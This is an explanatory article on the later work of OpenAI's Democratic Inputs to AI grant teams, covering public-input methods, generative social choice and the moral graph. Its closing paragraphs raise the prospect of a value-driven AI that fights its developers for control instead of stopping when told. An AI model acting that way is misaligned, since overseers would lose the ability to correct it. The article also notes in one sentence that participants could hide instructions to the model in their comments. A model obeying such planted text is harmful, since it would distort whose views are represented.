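# What the teams funded by OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grants did next

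## The ten grants and where the teams went next

In 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. The programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to build and test ways for the public to help decide how AI systems behave. Most of the work concerned large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can write, summarise and answer questions. The company that makes a model usually decides how it responds when a user asks for, say, legal advice or an opinion on a politician.

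OpenAI's nonprofit arm opened the programme in May 2023 with a call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). Each team had to build a prototype, test it with at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October and release its code under an open-source licence. Applicants could pick from a list of questions about model behaviour, such as whether AI assistants should offer emotional support. OpenAI said it cared less about the answers than about improving the process for reaching them, and that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least at that stage.

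OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of its employees and outside experts on democratic governance chose ten teams, which showed their prototypes to one another and to OpenAI staff at a demo day in September 2023. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), published the following January, reports that many teams found public opinion shifted often, even from one day to the next. Some found that people who signed up online were more optimistic about AI than the teams wanted their samples to be.

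In the January post, OpenAI also promised to form a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in its models. It promised to keep working with the grant teams too, "including running pilots to incorporate the grant prototypes into steering our models".

### Measuring agreement across groups

Much of the later work uses a few ideas from the grant period. One is the collective dialogue, an online session in which many people answer open questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. Participants supply the options themselves, as in a town meeting, but they can respond without waiting for a turn to speak, as in a survey.

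Bridging-based ranking ranks statements by how well they do across groups that usually disagree, because ranking by total support would let a large group outvote a small one every time. The simplest version, max-min agreement, scores a statement by its level of agreement in the group that agrees with it least. If 90% of one group and 40% of another support a statement, it scores 40. A second statement with 70% and 65% support scores 65 and ranks higher. The second statement still ranks higher if the first group is twice the size of the second, even though the first statement then has more support overall (73% against 68%).

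The result depends heavily on how the organisers define the groups. The Collective Dialogues team, which worked with US participants, produced guidelines that each had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. OpenAI also reported that every session included a small group who felt strongly that restricting what an AI assistant may answer was always wrong. Grouping participants by party can hide such a minority, because support can still be high in all three parties.

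### The ten teams

One presenter at the demo day, recorded in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), sorted the teams by whether they worked on example cases, on who takes part, or on how to combine opinions. The table follows the project list that OpenAI (2023) keeps with the teams' code.

| Team | Grant project | Main later work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case Law for AI Policy | A store of example cases, with judgments from experts and the public | Workshops with OpenAI (2024); the PolicyPad tool (2025) |
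| Collective Dialogues | AI policy drafted from collective dialogues | Further dialogues on the Remesh platform; a joint paper with the Case Law team (2024) |
| Deliberation at Scale | Small-group video calls with an AI facilitator | Dembrane, a dialogue platform |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | A chatbot that asks people about their values and maps the answers | A paper on the resulting "moral graph" (2024) |
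| Energize AI | Aligned, a platform for proposing and rating guidelines | Not established |
| Generative Social Choice | A short list of statements that fairly represents many opinions | Further research on the same problem |
| Inclusive.AI | Online voting for underserved groups | Not established |
| Rappler | Linked online and face-to-face consultations | Not established |
| Ubuntu-AI | A platform that pays African artists for training data | Not established |
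| Recursive Public | Connected online deliberations in several communities | A member's part in the "Democracy Levels" paper (2025) |

"Not established" leaves the question open. Those teams may well have carried on.

### What OpenAI did with the prototypes

Three months after the January post, Teddy Lee, a product manager on the new Collective Alignment team, gave a public talk on its progress, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). He said the team was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into OpenAI's development and deployment processes, and described one process for deciding how a chatbot should respond to questions about mental health. Experts first review example cases and decide which features of a case matter. Members of the public then look at the same cases, say what outcomes and values the model should serve, and vote on one another's contributions. Finally, the experts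 write specific model behaviours to fit what the public chose.

The work is split this way because a psychologist may know how best to encourage someone to see a therapist, but have no special authority on whether a chatbot should do so. The first step is recognisably the Case Law team's method. Kevin Feng, a doctoral student at the University of Washington and a member of that team, gave the second half of the talk.

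The expert part of this did happen. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 online workshops that OpenAI held with a small group of outside researchers between January and April 2024. Nine clinical mental health experts took part. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid them, and either OpenAI or one of its collaborators set each agenda. In the earlier weeks the experts mostly sorted example user queries into categories, and later they drafted and voted on rules for the model.

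This is the clearest sign of a pilot with a grant team, though it is harder to tell how far the pilot got. Feng and colleagues kept their analysis and research outputs separate from the company's. The sessions they describe involved only experts and did not include the public vote that Lee outlined.

OpenAI's next public steps concerned its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people who had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It said early findings had "directly informed some modifications" but did not specify which.

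That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave a fuller account. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained the ranking, and rated criteria for a good response. They could also add their own criteria. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

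The researchers drafted changes to the Spec based on those gaps, some by hand and some with an automated loop, and took them through internal review. OpenAI deferred some and set others aside, but it adopted the rest, so public input did affect the document that governs its models. One adopted change concerned the generation of political content, according to LLMBase's short news item *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

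There is no sign that the August procedure drew on a grant team's method. OpenAI credited no grant team in either post, and the procedure lacks what made the grant projects distinctive. Participants worked alone, without discussion, and did not see or vote on the criteria that others wrote. The use of concrete prompts instead of abstract principles resembles the Case Law project, but asking people to compare model responses was standard practice in AI training well before the grants, so I put little weight on the resemblance.

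The follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), turned the criteria from that survey into a public dataset of 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. A condensed version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, those with the highest average ratings. Averages favour the majority, which max-min agreement is meant to avoid, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. In a second study, people preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The researchers also used the scores to compare several GPT-5 models, but not to train one.

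The grants are connected to this later work through the people involved. Tyna Eloundou, who wrote the January 2024 post with Lee, worked on both the survey and the dataset. OpenAI has since said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

### Case Law for AI Policy

The Case Law team started from the problem that written rules can be hard to apply to specific questions. For example, an instruction to "consider both sides" of a political issue is unclear when a Canadian user asks how the Green Party's climate policy compares with those of three other parties. The team's approach was to collect cases, meaning example queries, and have people judge them, much as courts build up precedent. For its work on legal advice, it began with 33 cases and asked 20 legal experts what mattered in deciding whether a response was appropriate. It then varied each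 case by those factors, such as how recent the information must be, to produce many more.

The mental-health workshops led the team to change direction. The experts were writing rules for a model without seeing a model follow them. One worried that a rule might seem good but "have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". They also lost a lot of time to wording. Discussion went best when they had a realistic conversation in front of them. One expert who kept seeing the same mistake concluded that it needed a rule.

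Feng, Cheong and colleagues drew a general method from this in *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (2024), without yet naming OpenAI or the subject of the workshops. They borrowed from product design, where teams make a rough version early, try it and revise. In their method, a small group drafts rules together in real time, tests a model that follows the draft, and changes the rules based on what the model does. They argued that most schemes for public input collect people's views at the start and never let them check the result. That criticism fits OpenAI's 2025 survey fairly well, since the company listed as a limitation that it had not gone back to participants with the final proposals.

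PolicyPad is the software version of the method. A group writes its rules in a shared document, and each member has a private panel of example conversations alongside it. The software passes the draft rules to a model as standing instructions. A member can regenerate the model's last reply to see what the rules changed, or continue the conversation to look for where the rules fail. Members can also edit a reply until they like it, and a second model then suggests a rule that would steer replies that way.

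Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with 22 experts, ten from mental health and twelve from law, who worked in eight groups. Compared with a baseline tool, PolicyPad led to rules that were more novel relative to existing documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic, a rival developer, wrote for its Claude models. The new material included more specific guidance on when a model should defer to a human expert and on what it should find out early in a conversation before trying to help.

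Novelty doesn't show that a rule would make users better off, though. A rule can be absent from the Model Spec because nobody thought of it, or because a general document has no room for it. The experts also tested their drafts on Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, which the team chose because it had no detailed behaviour policy of its own. That makes sense for an experiment but leaves open how the rules would work in ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues describe the results as rough prototypes and leave turning them into production-ready rules for future work.

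### The Recursive Public and Energize AI

The Recursive Public brought together the British think tank Chatham House, the research organisation AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese community that runs online consultations. The team thought each deliberation should feed the next, because AI changes too quickly for a single consultation to stay useful. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1,000 people took part through Polis, a website where participants submit statements and vote on each other's.

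Participants agreed much more readily on general priorities than on hard questions. In the exercise on what AI governance should cover, 307 of 389 statements reached at least 70% agreement. When a youth group considered whether AI should adapt to local culture and law on matters such as LGBTQ rights, only 2 of 51 statements did. The two exercises involved different people and different questions, and the international group was largely self-selected (half of it worked in or around AI), so the size of the difference means little. Devine and colleagues wanted a longer trial because the pilot was too short to show whether one deliberation could inform another. They also urged OpenAI to stay in touch with the participants.

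Flynn Devine, the report's first author, later joined members of the Case Law and Collective Dialogues teams on a position paper about "Democracy Levels", a framework for democratic AI. The index ML Anthology lists it among the papers of ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper's first author, Aviv Ovadya, advised the grant programme and later founded the AI & Democracy Foundation, a nonprofit where Jim Chen of the Case Law team now works. The links between the programme's researchers seem to have lasted longer than their prototypes did inside OpenAI.

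Energize AI built Aligned, a platform where large numbers of people could propose and rate guidelines for AI models. Its algorithm resembled the one behind Community Notes, the feature on X that looks for notes that people with differing views find helpful. The Almanac, a local newspaper in California, later described Energize as a scheduling assistance company. This suggests that Energize changed its business, but it is unclear whether Aligned survived in some form. Co-founder Ethan Shaotran left Harvard to join the US Department of Government Efficiency and has since founded a defence start-up, according to WIRED's *One of DOGE's Young Engineers Is Now Running a Defense Tech Startup*.

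### Rappler, Inclusive.AI and Ubuntu-AI

These three teams dealt most directly with people whom online consultations tend to miss, which makes their results from the grant period useful. It is unclear what they built afterwards.

Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, made a chat room called aiDialogue in which ChatGPT moderated discussions under the name Rai. It ran more than a dozen consultations between September and November 2023, some with Rai and some with human moderators. The consultations produced at least 95 initial policy ideas. Participants found the human-moderated sessions more engaging and trustworthy. Rappler also found that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription software, made errors in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon that significantly changed some speakers' meaning.

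Inclusive.AI, a team of researchers from the University of Illinois, Stanford and Berkeley, studied voting methods. Participants received tokens that they could spread over many statements, putting more on those they cared about. According to OpenAI's summary, people preferred methods that show how strongly voters feel while giving everyone an equal say, and regarded them as fairer and more democratic. These two requirements conflict to some extent. Giving each person a fixed number of tokens is one way to meet both, because anyone who backs one statement heavily has fewer left for the rest.

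Ubuntu-AI, whose members included people at the University of Michigan and Makerere University in Uganda, planned for African artists to supply images and written descriptions of their work and be paid by developers who trained models on them. While most of the other teams asked what the public wanted AI to do, Ubuntu-AI was more concerned with who earns money from it, which a vote on model behaviour would not address.

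## Choosing statements that represent a population: generative social choice

Max-min agreement protects only the groups that the organisers thought to define. The Generative Social Choice team wanted a guarantee for any large enough group, even if nobody had identified it beforehand. Its method produces a slate, a short list of statements that represent the range of opinion in a population and can contradict one another.

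Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, already covers a similar task, which is electing a committee in which each group gets seats in proportion to its size. The theory assumes a fixed list of candidates, but there is no such list of opinions. Polis chooses only among the statements that participants submit, so a statement that would suit a fifth of them perfectly can't be chosen if nobody writes it.

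The team instead treated every possible short statement as a candidate. This meant finding good statements among a practically endless number and working out what people would think of statements they had never seen. The team used an LLM for both tasks.

Nobody can prove that an LLM will do these jobs well, so the team first proved that the process represents people fairly if the model answers certain questions, called queries, perfectly. The team then tested how close a real model comes to those perfect answers.

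### The two queries and the process

The discriminative query estimates how much a particular person would agree with a particular statement. The model predicts a rating from what the person wrote in a survey.

The generative query finds the statement that best suits part of a group. It takes a set of people and a number *r*, and returns the statement whose *r*-th highest rating in that set is as high as possible. This resembles max-min agreement, since a statement's score is the rating given by the least satisfied of its *r* supporters, but the query also selects the supporters.

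For *n* people and a slate of *k* statements, each statement should stand for *n*/*k* people. The process is greedy, meaning that it takes the best statement available in each round without looking ahead:

1. Ask the generative query for the statement that best suits some *n*/*k* of the people who don't yet have one.
2. Use the discriminative query to find the *n*/*k* people who would rate it highest.
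3. Assign those people to the statement and set them aside.
4. Repeat with everyone else until the slate has *k* statements.

With perfect answers, the slate always satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR). BJR requires each statement to have the same number of people assigned to it, apart from rounding. The slate fails if at least *n*/*k* people all rate the same statement, on the slate or not, at or above some level and all rate their assigned statements below that level.

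Suppose ten people rate statements about chatbots from 0 to 4, and a slate of two statements must be chosen to represent them. Five people care most about privacy and five about accuracy. Two similar privacy statements each get 4 from the privacy group and 2 from the accuracy group. An accuracy statement gets 4 from the accuracy group and 1 from the privacy group. The privacy statements average 3 each and the accuracy statement averages 2.5, so choosing by average rating would put both privacy statements on the slate. This violates BJR, because the five accuracy supporters are half the population and all prefer the accuracy statement, which was left out.

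In the first round of the greedy process, all three statements tie because each has five ratings of 4. If the process picks a privacy statement, it sets aside the five people who like it. Among the remaining five, the lowest rating is 2 for either privacy statement and 4 for the accuracy statement, so the process picks the accuracy statement second.

Now suppose that six people favour privacy and four favour accuracy. The second round then includes one leftover privacy supporter, who rates the accuracy statement at 1. The process picks a privacy statement again, which the four accuracy supporters rate at 2. BJR allows this because four people out of ten are too few to claim half the slate. On a slate of five statements, a group of two would be large enough to claim one, so a longer slate lets smaller minorities have a claim.

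The proof that the process works starts with any group large enough to complain and the round in which the process first set aside one of the group's members. The whole group was still waiting, so the query could have returned the statement they all like. Supporters of the statement it did return must rate that statement at least as highly, and the member set aside is one of them. That member has no complaint, so neither does the group.

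### How many opinions the model must read at once

The generative query has to take in the views of everyone not yet assigned a statement. This was a practical problem in 2023, when models could read much less text at a time. The team proved that querying small batches of people instead does not work in general. If each query covers slightly fewer than *n*/*k* people, no number of queries can guarantee BJR. Even if each covers an eighth of the population, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the population.

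For example, suppose there is one statement that everyone likes, and for every small batch of people another statement that only they like, just as much. When the model is given information about a batch, the narrow statement is as good an answer as the broad one. The model could therefore return a narrow statement every time and never find the one everyone likes.

Real opinions are probably more orderly than this. The team measured their complexity with the VC-dimension, a concept from learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest group of people such that, for every subset of the group, some statement appeals to exactly the people in that subset above some level. If people and statements were points in three-dimensional space, and people preferred closer statements, the VC-dimension would be 4.

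When this number, *d*, is finite, the model only needs to read a random sample for each query. The sample size grows in proportion to *k*⁴(*d* + log(*k*/*p*)), where *p* is the acceptable chance of failure. The total population doesn't appear in the formula, so in principle the method could serve a whole country. But the samples are large. With *d* at 4, five statements and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 people, multiplied by a constant. Sampling was no help in a trial with 100 participants, where the team condensed everyone's answers and gave the model all of them.

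### The trials on chatbots and abortion

In November 2023, the team ran its grant pilot on how far chatbots should personalise their answers. It surveyed 100 US residents, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. Respondents described their views in writing and rated six example statements on a five-point scale.

GPT-4 handled the discriminative query fairly well. The team gave it a participant's written answers and five of their ratings, and had it predict the sixth. Across 600 predictions, it was typically within one point, though its predictions tended towards the middle of the scale.

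The generative query was harder. When the model read everyone's opinions at once, it tended to write bland statements meant to please everyone, and small changes to the prompt changed the result. It did better when the team picked a participant at random, found the people most likely to agree with that person, and asked for a statement for that cluster alone. Four of the five statements on the final slate were written for such clusters.

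A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate, and the team assigned 20 of them to each statement. Seventy-five said their assigned statement "perfectly" captured their opinion, and another 18 said it "mostly" did. Nobody rated another statement on the slate higher than their assigned one.

These numbers are high, but the topic seems to have been an easy one, since even a generic statement satisfied many people. GPT-4 had written an example statement before it was given any responses, saying that chatbots should always offer an opt-out from personalisation, and 49 of the first 100 participants said that it captured their opinion perfectly. The team warned against comparing the two samples directly, because the first group had spent much longer thinking about the subject.

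Four of the five statements on the slate were also about privacy and user control. That is roughly proportional, since 72 of the first 100 participants had raised one or both themes, but it makes the slate repetitive. BJR doesn't penalise near-duplicates. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) adapts BJR to choosing among existing opinions and adds a separate requirement for diversity.

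A March 2025 version of the paper reports a trial on abortion policy, which is a better test because Americans disagree about it much more. The team again surveyed 100 people, produced five statements and showed them to a fresh sample of 100. This time 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, but the labels on the scale had changed, so the result isn't directly comparable with the chatbot one. The other 16 could have shared a view that the slate left out, since a group needs 20 people to claim one of the five statements.

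The paper is by Sara Fish, Paul Gölz, David Parkes, Ariel Procaccia, Gili Rusak, Itai Shapira and Manuel Wüthrich. The final version appeared in 2026 in the *Journal of the ACM*, a leading computer science journal. Procaccia records in *Working Papers* that it replaced the paper from EC 2024, a conference on economics and computation.

### Word limits and imperfect answers

The original process had two practical weaknesses. Organisers had to fix the number of statements in advance but couldn't control their length, and the proof didn't hold if the model made mistakes. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up presented at ICML, addressed both. Its acknowledgements list US research funders, the Cooperative AI Foundation and an OpenAI programme that gives researchers credits for using its models, so the 2023 grant doesn't seem to have paid for this work directly.

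In the new process, organisers set a total number of words and divide it equally among the participants. A statement can be included if its supporters' combined shares cover its length. With 100 people and a 100-word slate, a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters. The process starts at the highest rating and uses the model to write statements of various lengths that as many people with unused shares as possible would rate that highly. It adds a statement when it has enough supporters, and lowers the required rating when it can't find one.

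Each person has an equal share of the word budget, so common views get more space. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading. The word-budget version of BJR requires giving the majority view nine-tenths of the text.

Boehmer and colleagues described the model's mistakes with four numbers:

- β is the largest error, in rating points, when the model predicts how someone would rate a statement.
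- γ is the share of the best possible support that a generated statement achieves. At 0.8, a statement that could have had 50 supporters might get only 40.
- δ is how many rating points lower that support may be than the query asked for.
- μ allows for the model's habit of writing less than the word limit. At 0.9, it does as well as could be expected only in comparison with statements up to 90% of the permitted length.

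They proved that the slate satisfies BJR with an allowance of (2β + δ, 1/(γμ)). The second number is how many times larger a group must be before the guarantee covers it. If γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9, this is about 1.39, so the group in the example above would need 28 supporters instead of 20 to be assured a statement.

The first number is how far people's ratings of their assigned statements can fall short. The prediction error β counts twice because the process can underestimate how much people would like one statement and overestimate how much they would like the one it assigns them. If β and δ are both 1, the shortfall can reach three points, which is a lot on a six-point scale.

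The team also showed that no other process could do much better with equally unreliable answers. The rating allowance is the best possible. The size allowance is close to the best possible for long slates, but there is more room for improvement on short ones. With the same γ and μ and a slate of five statements, their lower bound requires groups to be only about 11% larger, rather than 39%.

In simulations with artificial preferences, the slates came much closer to exact BJR than the theorem guarantees. However, nobody knows the four numbers for a real model. The process runs without them, but organisers would need them to tell participants how strong the guarantee is.

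### Testing PROSE

Boehmer and colleagues built a working version called PROSE, the Proportional Slate Engine, with OpenAI's GPT-4o answering both queries. It needs only a piece of text from each person and a word limit, whereas the earlier version depended on a detailed survey.

They tried it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, two about birth control and one about an obesity drug. They also used comments from 41 participants in a Polis consultation on improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The word limits allowed two words per reviewer and four per Bowling Green participant.

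The comparison methods included a version of PROSE that chose five statements of any length, and another that sorted people into clusters and wrote a statement for each. Two more asked GPT-4o for a proportional slate in a single prompt, one with everyone's opinions and one without. The table gives the average score, from 1 to 6, for how well people's assigned statements matched their views.

| Dataset | PROSE | Five statements of any length | Clusters | Single prompt with opinions | Single prompt without opinions |
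| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth control, ratings evenly spread | 3.42 | 3.05 | 3.14 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings only | 3.87 | 3.11 | 3.28 | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 3.20 | 3.02 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 2.76 | 2.79 | 3.06 | 2.54 |

PROSE came first every time. It beat the five-statement version even though that version's slates were two to three times longer. Five statements, however long, apparently weren't enough to cover the range of views. But on the obesity reviews, PROSE's lead over the five-statement version was not statistically significant, and neither was its lead over the prompt that contained no reviews.

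The main weakness is that no person rated any of these slates. A second GPT-4o procedure, which reasons through each case before giving a score, rated them in the participants' place. Boehmer and colleagues made it quite different from the procedure inside PROSE so that PROSE would not be evaluated by its own scoring method. The two procedures' scores had a fairly low correlation. That helps make the evaluation independent, but both procedures are supposed to measure the same people's preferences, so at least one must often be wrong.

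The team also looked for groups that a slate had unfairly left out. It took 100 statements for each dataset and checked whether enough people would have preferred each one to what they got. Enough people did for 5% to 19% of the statements when PROSE had chosen the slate, and for 13% to 68% when another method had. The test probably favours PROSE somewhat, because the 100 statements came from those it had generated along the way and could already have added to its slate.

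*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions, had LLMs summarise them, and recruited 4,500 more people to give their own opinion and rate a summary. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. This supports the reason for building PROSE, but the study tested ordinary summaries rather than slates with a proportionality guarantee, so it doesn't show that PROSE solves the problem. Having people rate PROSE's slates on this scale would be more informative than further tests with GPT-4o as the judge.

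Boehmer and colleagues themselves warned that the model could favour some viewpoints, and that participants could hide instructions to it in their comments. They said the method should at most inform political decisions.

### Common ground and simulated people

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), one of two follow-ups from that year, looks for a single statement that a whole population can accept. Its authors include Gölz and Procaccia, both from the grant team. The paper starts from the Habermas machine, an AI mediator that drafts group statements and has participants rank them. The machine's voting rule favours majorities, so a slight majority could push through a statement that everyone else finds insulting.

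Their alternative gives each group veto power in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the people can block a statement if all its members prefer the same 70% of possible statements to it. This percentage depends on how often an LLM produces each kind of statement, so the choice of model and prompt affects how much power a minority has.

This version is also easier to implement because the model only has to produce sample statements. The earlier generative query requires it to find the best statement for a group, which Chooi and colleagues call much harder. They tested their method on preferences that ChatGPT made up for imaginary people. Asking an LLM directly for a common-ground statement also worked well, but much less well when the model was a poor match for the population. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies fairness rules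 to each word as the model writes.

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) brings the approach closer to an everyday chatbot. When a user asks a contentious question, such as whether military service should be compulsory, the chatbot would consult simulations of individual people and write an answer that reflects their range of views. The paper is about how to choose which simulated people to consult on each question. For example, the chatbot might consult ten out of 1,000 representing a country of millions. Several of the researchers, including Procaccia, work with Meta's research lab FAIR.

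PROSE would be too slow for this, since it took 31 to 65 minutes per slate. Kraiczy and colleagues instead predict where each simulated person stands and choose a proportional set before any of them answers. They proved that the number of simulations needs to grow only with the logarithm of the population. On political questions from Remesh and personal dilemmas from Reddit, their method represented the simulated people better than random choice or standard clustering did. They did not test whether it represented the real people behind the simulations, and they left writing the final answer to later work.

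*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects to replacing citizens with LLM simulations. It argues that LLMs lack the variety of perspectives that makes deliberation valuable, and that simulated citizens tend to drift towards the model's default views. If so, a simulated democracy would differ from a real one in kind as well as in accuracy.

The objection is weaker against the original trials, in which the model predicted ratings from what real people had written and a new group of people judged the slate. It is more serious for a chatbot that consults simulations of people every time someone asks a question, because the people being simulated would not be there to correct mistakes.

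## Turning public values into standards for AI models: the moral graph and Chain of Alignment

A developer can learn from a slate what a population thinks, but someone still has to decide which of its statements applies when a model answers a particular question. In 2024, two groups of former grantees published work on this step. Each wanted an alignment target, a description of good behaviour that developers can train or test a model against. The Democratic Fine-Tuning team, now the Meaning Alignment Institute, collected people's values and their judgements about which values are wiser. Members of the Collective Dialogues and Case Law teams asked the public for objectives and had experts write rules to achieve them.

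### Six criteria for an alignment target

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) came directly out of the grant and acknowledges support from OpenAI's programme. It objects to the kind of statement public consultations often produce. When Anthropic used Polis to collect principles for a model, the results included "The AI should be fun". Two people can vote for that and mean different things, and it gives a model little guidance on how to respond to a distressed user.

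Klingefjord and colleagues argued that an alignment target should meet six criteria:

- Fine-grained: it gives specific guidance for specific situations.
- Generalisable: the guidance carries over to situations that nobody considered.
- Scalable: the values get wiser as more people take part.
- Robust: even a group with a lot of resources would find it hard to manipulate.
- Legitimate: the people whom the model affects recognise and endorse its values.
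- Auditable: people can see which values shaped a response and where they came from.

These criteria are hard to meet together. A vote is open to everyone but usually offers only a few options. Court judgments are more detailed, but only a few people make them.

The team also rejected bridging-based ranking. They argued that people learn what matters in a situation through experience, so a search for values that everyone already shares would discard what more experienced people have learned. Generative social choice represents views in proportion to how many people hold them, whereas in the moral graph a value that few people hold can rank highest if others recognise it as wiser.

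### From an interview to a graph

The team defined a value as something people look for when making a choice, and not merely as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the intimacy is a value, because it reflects what the person cares about in the friendship.

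The process has six steps:

1. A participant picks a difficult question that a user might ask ChatGPT, and says what the model should consider in its answer.
2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what the participant has paid attention to in similar choices. If the participant gives a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan protects.
3. The software writes a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. It merges cards that mean the same thing.
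4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether the person in each story became wiser.
5. If most say yes, the software adds a link between the two values, along with the situation it applies to.
6. PageRank, an algorithm originally built to rank web pages, finds the top values for each situation.

On a question about parenting, for example, participants agreed that moving from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" was a gain in wisdom. Both values are meant to give a child a sense of achievement, and participants thought curiosity was the better way to do that. They found no such relationship between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, which are different things to care about.

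PageRank credits a value for each link that points to it, and gives more credit if the link comes from a highly ranked value. Suppose one participant judges value A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A. Both judgements then raise D's score, though nobody compared D with B. A count of direct votes would lose that information. The method assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over in this way, an assumption the team said needs more research.

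### The trial with 500 Americans

The team recruited 500 people who matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose among three deliberately divisive questions, which came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and a user asking what weapons the January 6th rioters had used. The process typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links.

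Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. The team also ran two Polis consultations with 300 people each, and the moral graph scored higher than Polis on every question about legitimacy.

The paper's abstract also reports that 89% thought the final graph was fair, but participants were asked only about their own value's place in it, not about the whole graph. Each person saw their value next to two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and said whether its position was fair. It is encouraging that people accepted having another value ranked above their own.

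The stories are probably the weakest part of the process. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and a well-written story might persuade people in either direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk but leave measuring it to later work. A simple test would be to give some participants the same story in reverse. Each link also received few votes. Participants saw three stories each, which makes about 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per link on average.

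Participants were about as likely to endorse cards written for a different question (38.3%) as cards written for their own (38.2%). The team took this as evidence that values generalise, but it may also mean that the cards are not very specific, if one about abortion suits a question about homework equally well. The software had also picked out cards similar to the participant's own, which would make the two rates closer.

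The most interesting finding suggests that the process might recognise expertise. In 60 of the interviews, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The value they expressed most often, in 22% of those interviews, was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgements came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank results, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. If this happened regularly, a process open to everyone could find relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts beforehand, but so far the detailed evidence covers only one value on one question.

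The interviews can also hide disagreement. One participant first wrote that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The chatbot eventually offered a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it for Christians only, because encouraging other faiths would violate their own. The chatbot replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users".

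That reassurance seems to conflict with the project's purpose. *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the Meaning Alignment Institute's early report on the trial, said the team wanted one model that people across parties and cultures could all consider wise. Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success because it got past the slogan. But the card leaves out the participant's considered objection to treating all religions alike.

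### The attempt to train a model

The 2024 paper covers collecting and combining values and leaves training to later work, though it suggests a possible method. For each point in a conversation, the developer would look up the top value for that situation, and people or another model would rate possible responses by how well they followed that value's card. The team said it was already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph.

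In *Wise AI*, a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Klingefjord promised an openly available model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. The project's final report on Manifund says only that it had found its funding elsewhere. The Meaning Alignment Institute did release the model, along with the data and the code that produced it. According to the institute's model card, *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), the model is a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, and no paper accompanies it.

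The institute trained WiseLLama on synthetic conversations, in which an LLM identified the kind of situation a user was in and what deserved attention, then wrote a response to match. WiseLLama also learned to mark which value each part of an answer was based on, so users can see what it is meant to attend to. This keeps the format of the values card, but the values came from an LLM's reasoning instead of the 500 Americans or any other members of the public. WiseLLama therefore can't show whether a moral graph makes a good alignment target, and the institute doesn't seem to have published a model that could.

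### Integrity and thick models of value

The Meaning Alignment Institute's later work focuses more on the form values should take than on asking the public for them. Its December 2024 post "Model Integrity" distinguished two ways to make a model predictable. A compliant model follows rules, while a model with integrity acts consistently on values that people can read and understand, including in situations that no rule covers. The institute argued that you might want compliance from an assistant but would want integrity from a co-founder.

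The post offered WiseLLama as a prototype. In a test with 78 crowd workers, participants found its responses more interesting and novel, though the institute said this was far from conclusive evidence of integrity.

Some readers thought the co-founder comparison worked against the proposal, because a co-founder with integrity may fight you for control of the company when your values differ. If developers get a model's values slightly wrong, they need it to stop when told, and a model that follows instructions is easier to correct. One reply was that instructions may become too complicated once many AI agents deal with one another, and that shared values could help them cooperate. That may be true, but developers would still need a way to correct an agent that has learned the wrong values.

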